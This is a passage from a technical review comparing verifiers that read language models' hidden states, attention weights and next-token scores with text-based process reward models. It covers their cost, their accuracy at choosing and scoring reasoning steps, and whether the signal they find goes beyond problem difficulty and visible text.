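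The end of a step is often the most informative place to read. By then the generator has processed the whole step, so its state can summarise the step's content. Ni and colleagues replaced one token's input at a time with the average over the whole solution and measured how much ReProbe's score changed. The final token had the largest effect in about 40% of steps, and the first token in 12.5%. A full stop had the largest effect in about 27% of steps, and the word "Wait" in about 2.5%, though "Wait" is also a cue that a verifier can read from the text.

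### What it costs

The designs differ greatly in how much they read. The table uses the example of a 300-token solution with ten steps and one answer. The generator has the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

| Verifier | Tokens read | Layers read | Numbers read | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' probe | Last token of each chunk | Last | 4,096 | Each intermediate answer |
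| HSRM | Last token of each step | Last | 41,000 | Finished solution |
| CLUE | Start and end of the reasoning | All | 262,000 | Finished solution |
| SWIFT | Every token | All | 39 million | Finished solution |
| ReProbe (hidden states) | Every token | All | 39 million | Each step |

A verifier can read even the larger inputs without filling the computer's memory. SWIFT's score depends on two sums, which a program can update after each token. ReProbe can discard a step's hidden states once it has scored the step.

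All of these verifiers need much less arithmetic than a text PRM. A transformer performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads. A text PRM with 7.6 billion parameters therefore needs about 4.6 trillion operations to read the 300 tokens, whereas HSRM needs about 50 million for its ten vectors. This agrees with Li and Zhu's estimate that HSRM reduces the computation needed for verification by about five orders of magnitude.

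The saving on the whole task is smaller, because the generator still has to write the solution, which takes about 4.8 trillion operations for an 8-billion-parameter model. Replacing the text PRM with HSRM would roughly halve the total arithmetic. The saving in time would probably be smaller still, because a PRM reads all the tokens in one pass while the generator writes them one by one.

The gap in measured running time is also smaller than the parameter counts suggest. On 500 MATH solutions, ReProbe took 13 or 14 seconds and a 7-billion-parameter PRM took 34 seconds, not counting the time to write the solutions. Some other PRMs took several minutes, but much of that difference comes from software. For example, one 1.5-billion-parameter PRM took 17 seconds and another of the same size took more than eight minutes.

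The fastest software for running transformers never stores attention weights in full, so collecting them requires slower methods. Training ReProbe took about 4 GPU-hours with hidden states and 32 with attention weights.

A small probe can also reduce how often a text PRM runs, rather than replace it. Ni and colleagues had ReProbe score every step and called a 7-billion-parameter PRM only when ReProbe's estimated chance of an error exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, this skipped about 56% of the PRM's evaluations on MATH and matched the PRM's PR-AUC of 0.585. The right threshold depends on the task. On ProofNet, a set of university-level proofs, a threshold of 0.3 lowered PR-AUC from 0.301 to 0.234, while a threshold of 0.1 prevented this drop but skipped only 31% of evaluations.

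### Access and retraining

An internal-state verifier requires running the generator with software that exposes its internal states. Customers of a commercial model usually receive only its text. Guo and colleagues report that SWIFT can also learn from next-token scores alone, so it can be used with some closed models that provide them. Recomputing the states from a finished text takes another pass through the generator, which removes most of the saving over a text verifier.

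Each probe is also fitted to one generator. Generators may have vectors of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the same position can mean different things in different models. A text PRM can read any model's solutions, although its accuracy may vary. Ni and colleagues say ReProbe must be trained separately for each generator, and they leave adapting it to fine-tuned versions of the same generator for future work.

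Retraining is fairly cheap once labelled solutions exist, but the labels can cost more than the computing. The ReProbe paper puts the cost of labelling about 32,000 solutions at roughly $200 in one place and more than $2,000 in another. HSRM needs only final-answer labels, which are cheaper when a program can check the answer. Trained on 25 GSM8K problems with 64 solutions each, it chose a correct solution 83.4% of the time. With 500 problems, this rose to 86.2%.

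## Do internal-state verifiers judge reasoning better than text verifiers?

Internal-state verifiers need far less compute to run than text verifiers, but they do not consistently judge reasoning better. In direct comparisons, they beat a small text verifier. The best 7-billion-parameter PRMs outperform them in mathematics, though a probe narrowly beats those PRMs in planning. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the input, because the verifiers usually also differ in size, in how much text they were pretrained on, and in whether they were trained on the generator's own solutions.

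### Choosing among finished solutions

Li and Zhu compared HSRM, an internal-state verifier with 2 to 3 million parameters, to EORM, a text verifier with about 55 million. Four Qwen3 generators, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, each wrote eight solutions to every problem from GSM8K, MATH, AIME and OlympiadBench, and each verifier picked one of the eight. HSRM's picks were right at least as often as EORM's in 15 of the 16 combinations of generator and dataset. With each of three Llama generators, HSRM beat EORM on both GSM8K and MATH, by 3.1 to 8.1 percentage points.

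However, EORM is a weak example of a text verifier. Both verifiers are two-layer transformers trained on solutions sampled from the generator, but HSRM's input has passed through dozens of layers of a generator trained on trillions of tokens. EORM must process the text with only its own two layers, trained on solutions to at most 500 problems. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of internal states from the benefit of a large model's pretraining.

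The same experiments included Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on consensus-filtered labels. HSRM nearly matched it on GSM8K, but the PRM did better on the three harder sets, especially AIME.

Both verifiers were at a disadvantage in this comparison. The PRM had no training on Qwen3's solutions, and Li and Zhu used only its score for the last step. Since this PRM learned to judge steps individually, its last score can fail to reflect an error it flagged earlier. HSRM had very little training data for the hardest problems, with at most 20 problems for AIME. The AIME test set has only 70 problems, so each one is worth 1.4 points.

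HSRM also did fairly well on problems unlike those in its training data. When it was trained only on GSM8K or MATH and then used to choose among OlympiadBench solutions, it beat EORM and came close to the PRM. Both HSRM and the PRM scored far below pass@8, so they often picked a wrong solution when a right one was available.

In *Reasoning with Confidence*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test of ReProbe on eight datasets in mathematics, planning and general knowledge. Qwen3-8B wrote ten solutions to each problem, or five for planning problems. The probe trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels picked a correct solution 62.8% of the time on average, compared with 61.5% for the best PRMs. A single attempt was correct 59.8% of the time. On mathematics alone, the best PRM scored slightly higher than the probe, with 89.7% compared with 89.0%.

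Simple scores do almost as well on this task. A score based only on the probabilities that Qwen3-8B gave to its own text reached 62.7%, just below the probe. Li and Zhu also compared HSRM with rules such as picking the shortest solution or the most probable one. Across 16 settings, the best rule in each trailed HSRM by an average of 0.6 points, beating it in two settings and tying in two. This comparison favors the rules, since nobody would know in advance which one to use. Even so, the gap is small enough that these results can provide little evidence that a verifier judges the reasoning itself.

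Accuracy at choosing solutions also hides how weakly HSRM ranks attempts at harder problems. Its within-problem AUROC for the four Qwen3 generators was between 0.64 and 0.68 on GSM8K, but only between 0.54 and 0.60 on MATH. With the 14-billion-parameter generator, HSRM picked a correct MATH solution 87.9% of the time despite an AUROC of 0.537, so most of that accuracy came from the generator.

### Comparing the inputs directly

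To isolate the effect of the input, Li and Zhu trained small verifiers on the same GSM8K solutions by Qwen3-1.7B. Some verifiers received hidden states, and one received the written text.

| What the verifier reads | Parameters | Within-problem AUROC | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the solution | 2.6 million | 0.519 | 82.2% |
| Hidden states at step boundaries, last layer | 2.1 million | 0.714 | 86.3% |
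| Hidden states at step boundaries, top four layers | 3.7 million | 0.724 | 86.9% |
| Text and the top four layers | 4.8 million | 0.707 | 86.2% |

With an AUROC of 0.519, the text verifier could barely tell right attempts from wrong ones. It started from random weights, so it had to learn language, arithmetic and error checking from solutions to 500 school problems. A verifier built on a pretrained language model would already be able to recognize that 6 × 8 is not 46. The experiment shows that this was too little data to learn to read mathematics from scratch, but it is weak evidence about how well a capable verifier could judge the same text.

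The last row of the table has the same problem. Adding text to the hidden states did not improve the results, but this text encoder provided almost no useful information.

The experiments show that a simple network can judge correctness from the hidden states. Li and Zhu replaced HSRM's transformer with a simpler 0.4-million-parameter network that processes each step's vector separately and averages the results. Its accuracy on GSM8K and MATH was within 1.7 points of HSRM's for every generator and sometimes exceeded HSRM's.

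A fairer test would fine-tune a pretrained text model on the same generator's solutions. Guo and colleagues came closest to this in the SWIFT experiments described earlier, where SWIFT did much better than a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter text model. This result favours internal states more clearly than the HSRM input test does. But the fine-tuned model also did worse than a text model without that fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning may not have worked well.

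### Judging individual steps

Ni and colleagues also tested whether verifiers can find wrong steps, which is closer to the purpose of process supervision. Qwen3-8B wrote the solutions, DeepSeek-R1 labelled every step, and each verifier scored the steps. The table shows PR-AUC for detecting wrong steps. Both probes in the table take attention weights and next-token scores as input.

| Verifier | Parameters | Mathematics | Planning and general knowledge | All eight datasets |
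|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 7 billion | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 7 billion | 0.500 | 0.594 | 0.559 |
| ReProbe, generator's labels | under 10 million | 0.461 | 0.618 | 0.559 |
| ReProbe, DeepSeek-R1's labels | under 10 million | 0.441 | 0.617 | 0.551 |
| Random scores | – | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |

In the final 2026 version of the work, the hidden-state probe described earlier averaged 0.604 with the generator's labels, higher than every PRM in the table. MBZUAI, the university where part of the team works, reports in *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026) that the top PRMs were still slightly better in mathematics.

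Outside mathematics, the probe's lead comes from planning. On the three planning datasets, the self-labelled probe averaged 0.764, compared with 0.738 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 0.533 for random scores. On the two general-knowledge datasets, an 8-billion-parameter PRM built on Llama 3.1 averaged 0.454 and the probe 0.399, but that PRM did much worse than the probe at planning.

ReProbe and the PRMs were trained only on mathematics, so the planning result needs an explanation. Artem Shelmanov, one of ReProbe's developers, told MBZUAI that the probe relies on the model's confidence, which works much the same way in every domain. He may be right, but ordinary measures of confidence do not transfer as well. On the calendar-planning problems, the generator's probability for each step had a PR-AUC of 0.483, compared with 0.486 for random scores and 0.779 for the self-labelled probe. If the probe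 measures confidence, it measures a kind that next-token probabilities alone do not show.

Another explanation is that the verifiers use different underlying models. ReProbe reads the states of Qwen3-8B, a general model, whereas the two strongest PRMs are built on Qwen2.5-Math, an older model specialised in mathematics. Qwen3-8B may represent planning problems better. ReProbe was also trained on 32,000 solutions by the generator it was judging, while the PRMs were trained on solutions by other models. Researchers would need to train a Qwen3-8B text PRM on the same 32,000 solutions to separate these effects from the effect of reading internal states instead of text.

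DeepSeek-R1 labelled the test steps and also supplied one probe's training labels, so that probe might have scored well by reproducing DeepSeek-R1's mistakes. But the probe trained on Qwen3-8B's labels did slightly better, so mistakes specific to DeepSeek-R1 cannot explain much of the result. Any mistakes the two models share could still have raised both probes' scores.

DeepSeek-R1's labels agreed with human labels on 95% of 17,067 steps from PRM800K and on 87% of 193 steps from university-level proofs. A 5% error rate could matter a great deal on GSM8K, where only about 6% of Qwen3-8B's steps are wrong. At that rate, nearly half of the steps marked wrong could be correct, and small differences between verifiers would mean little. DeepSeek-R1 is probably more accurate than that on GSM8K, whose problems are easier than the competition problems in PRM800K.

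### Combining a probe with a PRM

A system can use both internal states and text. Ni and colleagues used 200 training problems to fit a logistic regression, which computes a simple weighted combination of ReProbe's score and a PRM's score for each step. The combination had a higher PR-AUC than either verifier alone in all six cases.

| Verifier | MATH | GSM8K | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReProbe | 0.529 | 0.594 | 0.260 |
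| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 0.586 | 0.613 | 0.301 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K with ReProbe | 0.613 | 0.674 | 0.318 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.531 | 0.702 | 0.310 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with ReProbe | 0.573 | 0.710 | 0.327 |

Combining the probe with the PRM improves on the better of the two verifiers by 0.008 to 0.061. Ni and colleagues conclude that the two capture complementary aspects of the reasoning. A system that already runs a PRM can add the probe with little extra computation.

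The result is weaker as evidence that internal states contain something a text verifier misses. Combining any two verifiers that make different mistakes can work better than using either alone, so combining two text PRMs might also help. Testing that with the two PRMs in the table would have shown how much of the gain depends on reading internal states.

### Judging unfinished reasoning

ReProbe and the classifier PRMs score each step without seeing later ones, so the step-level results above already concern unfinished reasoning. Ni and colleagues also used the scores to guide generation. At each step, Qwen3-8B proposed five candidates, and the system kept the highest-scoring one. In mathematics, the best PRM reached 74.2% accuracy and the probe trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels reached 73.3%. On the other datasets, the probe led, 35.8% to 35.0%.

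All of these figures are lower than the accuracy of a single ordinary attempt by Qwen3-8B, which was right 87.4% of the time in mathematics and 43.3% elsewhere. Ni and colleagues had raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 to get varied candidates. A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely, which probably filled the search with poor candidates. The comparison between verifiers may still hold, but the experiment gives no reason to use either kind in this way.

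ReProbe's training solutions were also short, at no more than 256 tokens. A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens and try several approaches before writing its solution. This deliberation can mislead a verifier. In HSRM's thinking-mode test, described earlier, leaving it out raised within-problem AUROC for Qwen3-4B from 0.672 to 0.884.

Li and Zhu's explanation is that a hidden state can track a hypothesis the model later abandons. In the x + 1/x example, the states after step 2 would reflect the false value of 21 for x³ + 1/x³. Step 3 corrects it to 18, so a verifier that lowered its score because of step 2 could reject a solution that ends correctly. By the end of the deliberation, the states mostly reflect the conclusions the model has kept.

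If this is right, the state at step 2 misleads a verifier about the final answer but may be accurate about step 2, which is the information a verifier needs to judge that step's validity. HSRM learns only from final answers, so it cannot separate judging a step from predicting the final answer.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. HSRM picked a correct solution 87.0% of the time after reading only the last part and 86.3% after reading everything. The large change in AUROC probably had so little effect on these rates because few problems had both right and wrong attempts. If so, the AUROC is also based on few problems.

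### Finding the step where a solution fails

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (October 2026), Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues had the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 deliberate on about 36,000 hard mathematics problems, usually four times each. They divided these long deliberations into steps of at least 400 tokens and used rollouts to estimate prefix value at about 60% of the steps in each failed attempt.

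They then looked for the step after which the attempt could no longer recover. Let V*(t) be the highest value at step t or at any later step of the same attempt. The target is the first step where

V*(t) ≤ 0.1.

Taking the highest later value ignores temporary dips. In the x + 1/x example, V* is 0.875 up to step 3 and zero after step 4, so the target is the valid step 4, not the false step 2. This target is nearly the same as the point of no return in the coding-agent study, but without a confidence bound.

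The definition divides failed attempts into three types. In a capability gap, V* is at most 0.1 before the model has written anything. In a near miss, V* stays above 0.1 to the end, so another continuation might still succeed. In the remaining attempts, called midway failures here, V* falls to 0.1 or below at some step.

The study's main probe was a four-layer transformer with about 17 million parameters at the larger scale. It read one vector per step from two of the generator's layers and learned from final-answer labels. A failed attempt counted as missed if, at the last step, the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right.

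| Type of failure | Share of failures (8B) | Missed (4B) | Missed (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Midway failure | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 9% | 49% | 47% |

The probe therefore passes most wrong answers at this threshold, even though its scores are well calibrated overall. This is possible because only about 17% of the larger model's attempts fail. A stricter threshold would catch more failures but also reject more correct attempts.

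The probe catches near misses better than midway failures, perhaps because the generator has not settled on one answer in a near miss but may have settled firmly on a wrong one in a midway failure. At the larger scale, the probe scored a randomly chosen midway failure above a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time. Another probe, which read the same states but learned from rollout success rates, did so only 40% of the time. Subhnil and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training target, since near misses have higher success rates at the end by definition. The two probes also differed in other ways, so the experiment does not prove that the training target caused the reversal.

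Neither type of miss rate separates capability gaps from midway failures, because the rates for the two differ by less than two points. Another classifier was used to distinguish them, based on one failed attempt per problem. For the larger model, its AUROC was 0.646 when it used hidden states directly, below the 0.666 of the best baseline that did not use them. It beat that baseline, with 0.721, only when it used the states through a transcoder, a tool that rewrites part of a layer's calculation as a very long list of features. For the smaller model, the corresponding scores were 0.580, 0.618 and 0.667.

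The main probe was only slightly better than simple text features at predicting whether the final answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both the smaller and the larger model. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked and how long its sentences were, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is below the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance as the minimum meaningful improvement. These features are also a much weaker baseline than a text PRM.

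No single probe located the target step better than a rule that always picks the step a fixed fraction of the way through an attempt, without using the text or the internal states. This rule works fairly well because the target usually comes late. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the target.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the rule succeeded in 46.9% of cases and a probe trained to find the target step in 46.3%. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging the predictions of five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 5.0) under one training setup, but the gain under the other could have been chance. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the only probe tested was trained to predict prefix value. It succeeded in 42.9% of cases, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

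That value probe is also relevant to the earlier argument that internal states should help most with predicting value. Its estimates were off by 0.126 on average, while always predicting zero would have been off by 0.109. Always predicting zero is hard to beat when most true values are close to zero, but the result still provides no evidence that the probe estimated value accurately at each step.

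Technical problems weaken these negative results. The software read some vectors up to 512 tokens too early, so in about half of the attempts the vector meant for the final step came from an earlier one. The target steps are also uncertain, since each value comes from only 4 to 16 rollouts. Of 815 attempts that one round of rollouts classed as midway failures, a separate round classed 84 differently. Subhnil and colleagues think this noise matters more than the misplaced vectors. The rollouts were also limited to 4,096 tokens, so some prefixes may have counted as hopeless only because too much work remained, as happened in Bulut's experiments.

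A verifier that works during generation has a harder task than these probes, which had access to the whole attempt. A fall in value may or may not be permanent, depending on steps the generator has not yet written, and no verifier can predict those with certainty from the prefix. The study did not test a text PRM on finding the target step, so it gives no evidence that reading the text would work better.

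### The comparisons side by side

The table lists only comparisons between internal-state verifiers and methods that don't use internal states. Percentages are accuracies, and the other numbers are PR-AUC for detecting wrong steps or AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| Task | Internal-state verifier | Compared with | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among eight solutions | HSRM, 2–3 million parameters | EORM, 55 million | HSRM or a tie in 15 of 16 settings |
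| Choosing among eight solutions, GSM8K | HSRM, 2–3 million | PRM, 7 billion | Nearly equal |
| Choosing among eight solutions, harder mathematics | HSRM, 2–3 million | PRM, 7 billion | PRM |
| Finding wrong steps, mathematics | ReProbe, under 10 million | PRM, 7 billion | PRM, 0.51 to 0.46 |
| Finding wrong steps, planning | ReProbe, under 10 million | PRM, 7 billion | ReProbe, 0.76 to 0.74 |
| Finding wrong steps, general knowledge | ReProbe, under 10 million | PRM, 8 billion | PRM, 0.45 to 0.40 |
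| Choosing each next step, mathematics | ReProbe, under 10 million | PRM, 7 billion | PRM, 74.2% to 73.3% |
| Predicting wrong answers after long deliberation | Probe, 15–17 million | Eleven text features | Probe, 0.81 to 0.77–0.78 |
| Locating the point past recovery | Four-layer probes | Fixed-position rule | Equal at 4B; rule at 8B, 50.3% to 42.9% |

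## Does the internal signal go beyond the problem's difficulty and the visible text?

A probe can predict failure without detecting anything wrong with the reasoning. Generators fail more often on hard problems, so a probe that recognises a hard problem will often predict failure correctly before the generator has written any steps. A probe can also pick up signs visible in the text, such as a conclusion that breaks off halfway. In either case, a verifier could get the same information without using internal states. Few early studies of probes ruled out these explanations, but several studies from 2026 set out to test them.

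### Splitting AUROC in two

AUROC compares every correct attempt with every incorrect one. Some of these pairs come from the same problem and the rest from different problems. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut splits the overall figure, called pooled AUROC, accordingly:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC,

where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem.

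The earlier example, in which a generator gets nine of ten attempts right on an easy problem and one of ten on a hard one, shows how the parts combine. For a score that depends only on the problem, the 100 pairs divide as follows:

| Pairs | Number | Credit for correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Both attempts at the same problem | 18 | 9 (every pair is a tie) |
| Correct attempt at the easy problem, incorrect at the hard one | 81 | 81 |
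| Correct attempt at the hard problem, incorrect at the easy one | 1 | 0 |

Here λ is 0.18, within-problem AUROC is 0.5 and between-problem AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988. The pooled figure is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90, as before. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of such a pair of problems, in which a coding agent completed one task from the Django software project in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten.

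λ shrinks as the number of problems grows. In the collections of agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, at most about 0.07% of pairs came from the same model attempting the same task. If a probe went from guessing to perfect ranking within tasks and nothing else changed, pooled AUROC would rise by at most about 0.00035. When a dataset has one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and pooled AUROC provides no direct evidence about whether a probe can distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same problem.

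### How far difficulty alone can go

Bulut tested how well difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct, scoring each of 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 by the share of the other attempts at the same problem that were correct. This score uses neither the question nor the solution. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was either 0 or 1. The score still had an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 for published probes. On 64 graduate-level science questions, each attempted 256 times by Llama-3.3-70B, the same kind of score had an AUROC of 0.917.

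This does not show that the published probes detect only difficulty, because two predictors can have the same AUROC for different reasons. Testing whether they do requires many attempts at each problem. Bulut found a public set of 128 MATH problems, each with 256 solutions by the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Bulut also reconstructed an earlier probe by Joey David that had seemed to predict success after only four tokens.

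The reconstruction worked: its pooled AUROC was 0.849, compared with David's 0.84. Bulut then tested the same probe within individual problems, using the 22 that had enough successes and failures.

| Tokens of reasoning | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

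At four tokens, the within-problem figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.466 to 0.527, so any average advantage over guessing must be small. The pooled figures also suggest that the probe doesn't follow the reasoning. If it did, it should improve as the generator writes more, but it gets worse. Bulut's explanation is that the hidden state after four tokens still mostly reflects the prompt, and reflects it less as the generator continues.

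A probe trained on many problems might learn difficulty and miss a weaker signal about the attempt. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained the probe again. Its within-problem AUROC was 0.490 after four tokens, 0.556 after 32 and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. Probes trained separately for each problem found a strong signal in three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. In two of the three, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the generator had answered without reasoning. Only 84 of the 2,178 failures came from these three problems. Bulut ran these checks after the main results, but they suggest that an early signal about the attempt exists but is usually weak.

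Bulut also ran a test, with rules fixed in advance, on the two small models from the restart experiment. The baseline's inputs were the identity of the answering model, the problem's topic and official difficulty level, and simple statistics of the problem's wording. Bulut then added fifteen summaries of the generator's next-token scores and hidden states over its first 512 tokens to these inputs. On held-out problems, AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.853, a gain of 0.026 with a 95% confidence interval of −0.054 to 0.167.

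That interval includes zero, so the test detected no gain, but it also includes gains large enough to matter. The test included only 33 attempts. The added features were summaries, such as the average size of the hidden state, and a probe given the full vectors might have found more. The within-problem results are much better evidence.

### Difficulty early, correctness late

Bulut's within-problem tests cover only the first 512 tokens, and the signal about a particular attempt may appear later. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, looked for that signal in four measures of a model's certainty about each next token, using five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. For every model and measure, certainty was better at identifying questions the model usually gets right than at telling right answers from wrong ones on the same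 question. For GPT-OSS-20B, certainty was nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones on the same question.

Information about a question's difficulty was available early in the response, while the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end. Zhou and colleagues therefore used certainty at the start of a response to decide how many responses to generate for a question, and certainty near the end to weight each response's vote. This method reached 79.54% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for a majority vote over 256 responses, and generated 82% fewer tokens. A difficulty signal can therefore be useful even though it doesn't show whether a particular solution is going wrong.

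Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the same timing in agents. Monitors, including probes on hidden states, had within-task AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run and improved later. Stopping unpromising runs early would have saved resources only if the monitors had reached an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Deciding in advance which tasks should get more computation worked better.

This timing also fits the results for HSRM, which reads finished solutions and had within-problem AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.68 with Qwen3 generators. Difficulty cannot explain those figures, but a good reader of the text might do as well.

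Probes of correctness can also be expected to work less well than probes of the model's own decisions. *Reasoning Theater* showed that hidden states can predict early which answer a generator will give. According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a model's states must encode its decisions, such as refusing to answer, but whether an answer is right also depends on facts about the world that the model may not represent. In that paper's experiments on factual questions, hidden states improved predictions of correctness over features of the prompt by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. Probes may do better in mathematics, because the correct answer follows from the problem and a generator could in principle work it out.

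### Is the judgement already in the output?

Even a probe that detects errors may be using information that the generator's output already reveals. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied an extreme case. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, the premises of a logical argument and a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest contained a single change of meaning that made them invalid, such as a negated statement.

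The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for argument forms absent from its training data. The hidden states seem to contain information about validity that only a probe can detect.

Villuri and colleagues then looked at the scores that the model gives to its two possible answers. The difference between them is called the logit margin:

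m = u(YES) − u(NO),

where u is the next-token score. The model answers YES whenever m is above zero. The margin had an AUROC of 0.887 without any probe or training, so it was usually higher for valid conclusions. But it was above zero for all 1,200, by 4.6 standard deviations on average. A valid conclusion with a margin of 4 and an invalid one with a margin of 2, for example, would both get a YES.

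Moving the threshold from zero to about 2.93 raised accuracy to 81.0% on forms of argument not used to choose the threshold. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. The examples moved the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and raised accuracy to 81.9%, but changed how the margin ranked the conclusions much less.

In larger models, the margin captured almost everything the probe did. The accuracies below are for a forced choice between YES and NO, and the leads were calculated before rounding.

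| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The probe's remaining lead is small but has some value. When answering in free form, the 4-billion-parameter model misjudged 82 of the 1,200 conclusions, and the probe judged 63% of those correctly. The probe's overall accuracy was only 1.8 percentage points higher than the model's, so it must also have misjudged about 30 conclusions that the model judged correctly.

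Next-token scores are also internal states, but they are much easier to obtain than hidden states, and some commercial models provide them. ThinkPRM, the critique-writing verifier described earlier, already uses them this way, since P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no)) equals σ(m). But a generator reasoning about a problem does not normally produce such a margin for its own steps. Getting one would require asking it about each step, which takes extra computation.

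### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to diagnose why a model's answers are uninformative. They distinguish three cases:

| Case | Logit margin | Probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | A different threshold |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Access to hidden states |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Neither of these |

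The logic task is mostly miscalibrated. In a second task, the model followed an ant's moves on a grid and judged a statement of where it ended up. The false positions were the true endpoints of other trials, so the statement alone did not reveal whether it was true. With four to six moves, the signal was close to absent, with an AUROC of 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe. With two or three moves, which the model could partly work out, they were 0.587 and 0.704. The probe's lead of 0.118 was bigger than in the logic task. If the pattern is general, hidden states would add most when a generator is near the limit of its ability, but the evidence comes from one artificial task and a very small model.

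Even the probe's success on the logic task partly reflects the wording of the conclusions. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included. An argument can't be checked without its premises, so that probe must have relied on how plausible the conclusion sounded. Wording helped much less when the conclusion swapped the roles of two things but kept the same words, as in changing "the nurse called the doctor" to "the doctor called the nurse". On these conclusions the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, which is good evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with the premises.

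Wording mattered even more when the models wrote the conclusions themselves. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, had an AUROC of 0.947 under the stricter of two marking standards, compared with 0.818 for the hidden-state probe. These small models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader can spot without following the argument. Before the model began its answer, four features of the problem's difficulty also did better than every hidden-state probe.

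Poor labels can also create a false signal. A simple keyword-matching rule marked 15.7% of the written conclusions as correct, while two language-model judges accepted only 5.5%. A probe trained on the keyword labels can score well by learning which answers contain the expected keywords. Villuri and colleagues conclude only that the usual experiments cannot show that hidden states carry information beyond difficulty and the visible text when a model writes freely, not that such information is absent.

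Experiments with code have controlled for both difficulty and style. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) mainly studied diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. A probe on one such model, DiffuCoder, had an AUROC of 0.842 when only attempts at the same programming problem were compared. On programs that differed by tiny edits, such as replacing "<" with "<=", its AUROC was 0.670, still better than chance, so it was not just recognising untidy code.

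But the model's own certainty about its tokens did about as well, at 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, certainty scored slightly higher than the probe, 0.703 to 0.677. The DiffuCoder comparison covers only 19 problems, and Miglani and colleagues chose the best layer using the same data they report results on, which favours the probe. These tests also used finished programs.

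### Reading the signal before an answer appears

The most detailed evidence about unfinished reasoning comes from a looped language model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times. Each question gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. A probe read hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the test included only responses that had not stated an answer by that point.

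Kirin used two sets of questions. The second contained only problems that need three or four applications of a rule, which allowed a better test of difficulty. In the table, the word-count reader uses weighted counts of words and short letter sequences. DeBERTa and Qwen2.5-1.5B are pretrained language models that Kirin fine-tuned to predict correctness from the same text. All figures are AUROCs, and a dash means that a combination does not apply or has no comparable figure.

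| Predictor | First set, all pairs | Second set, all pairs | Second set, same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token certainty | 0.515 | 0.530 | – |
| Token certainty and question features | – | 0.681 | 0.52 |
| Word-count reader | 0.641 | – | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 | 0.651 | 0.616 |
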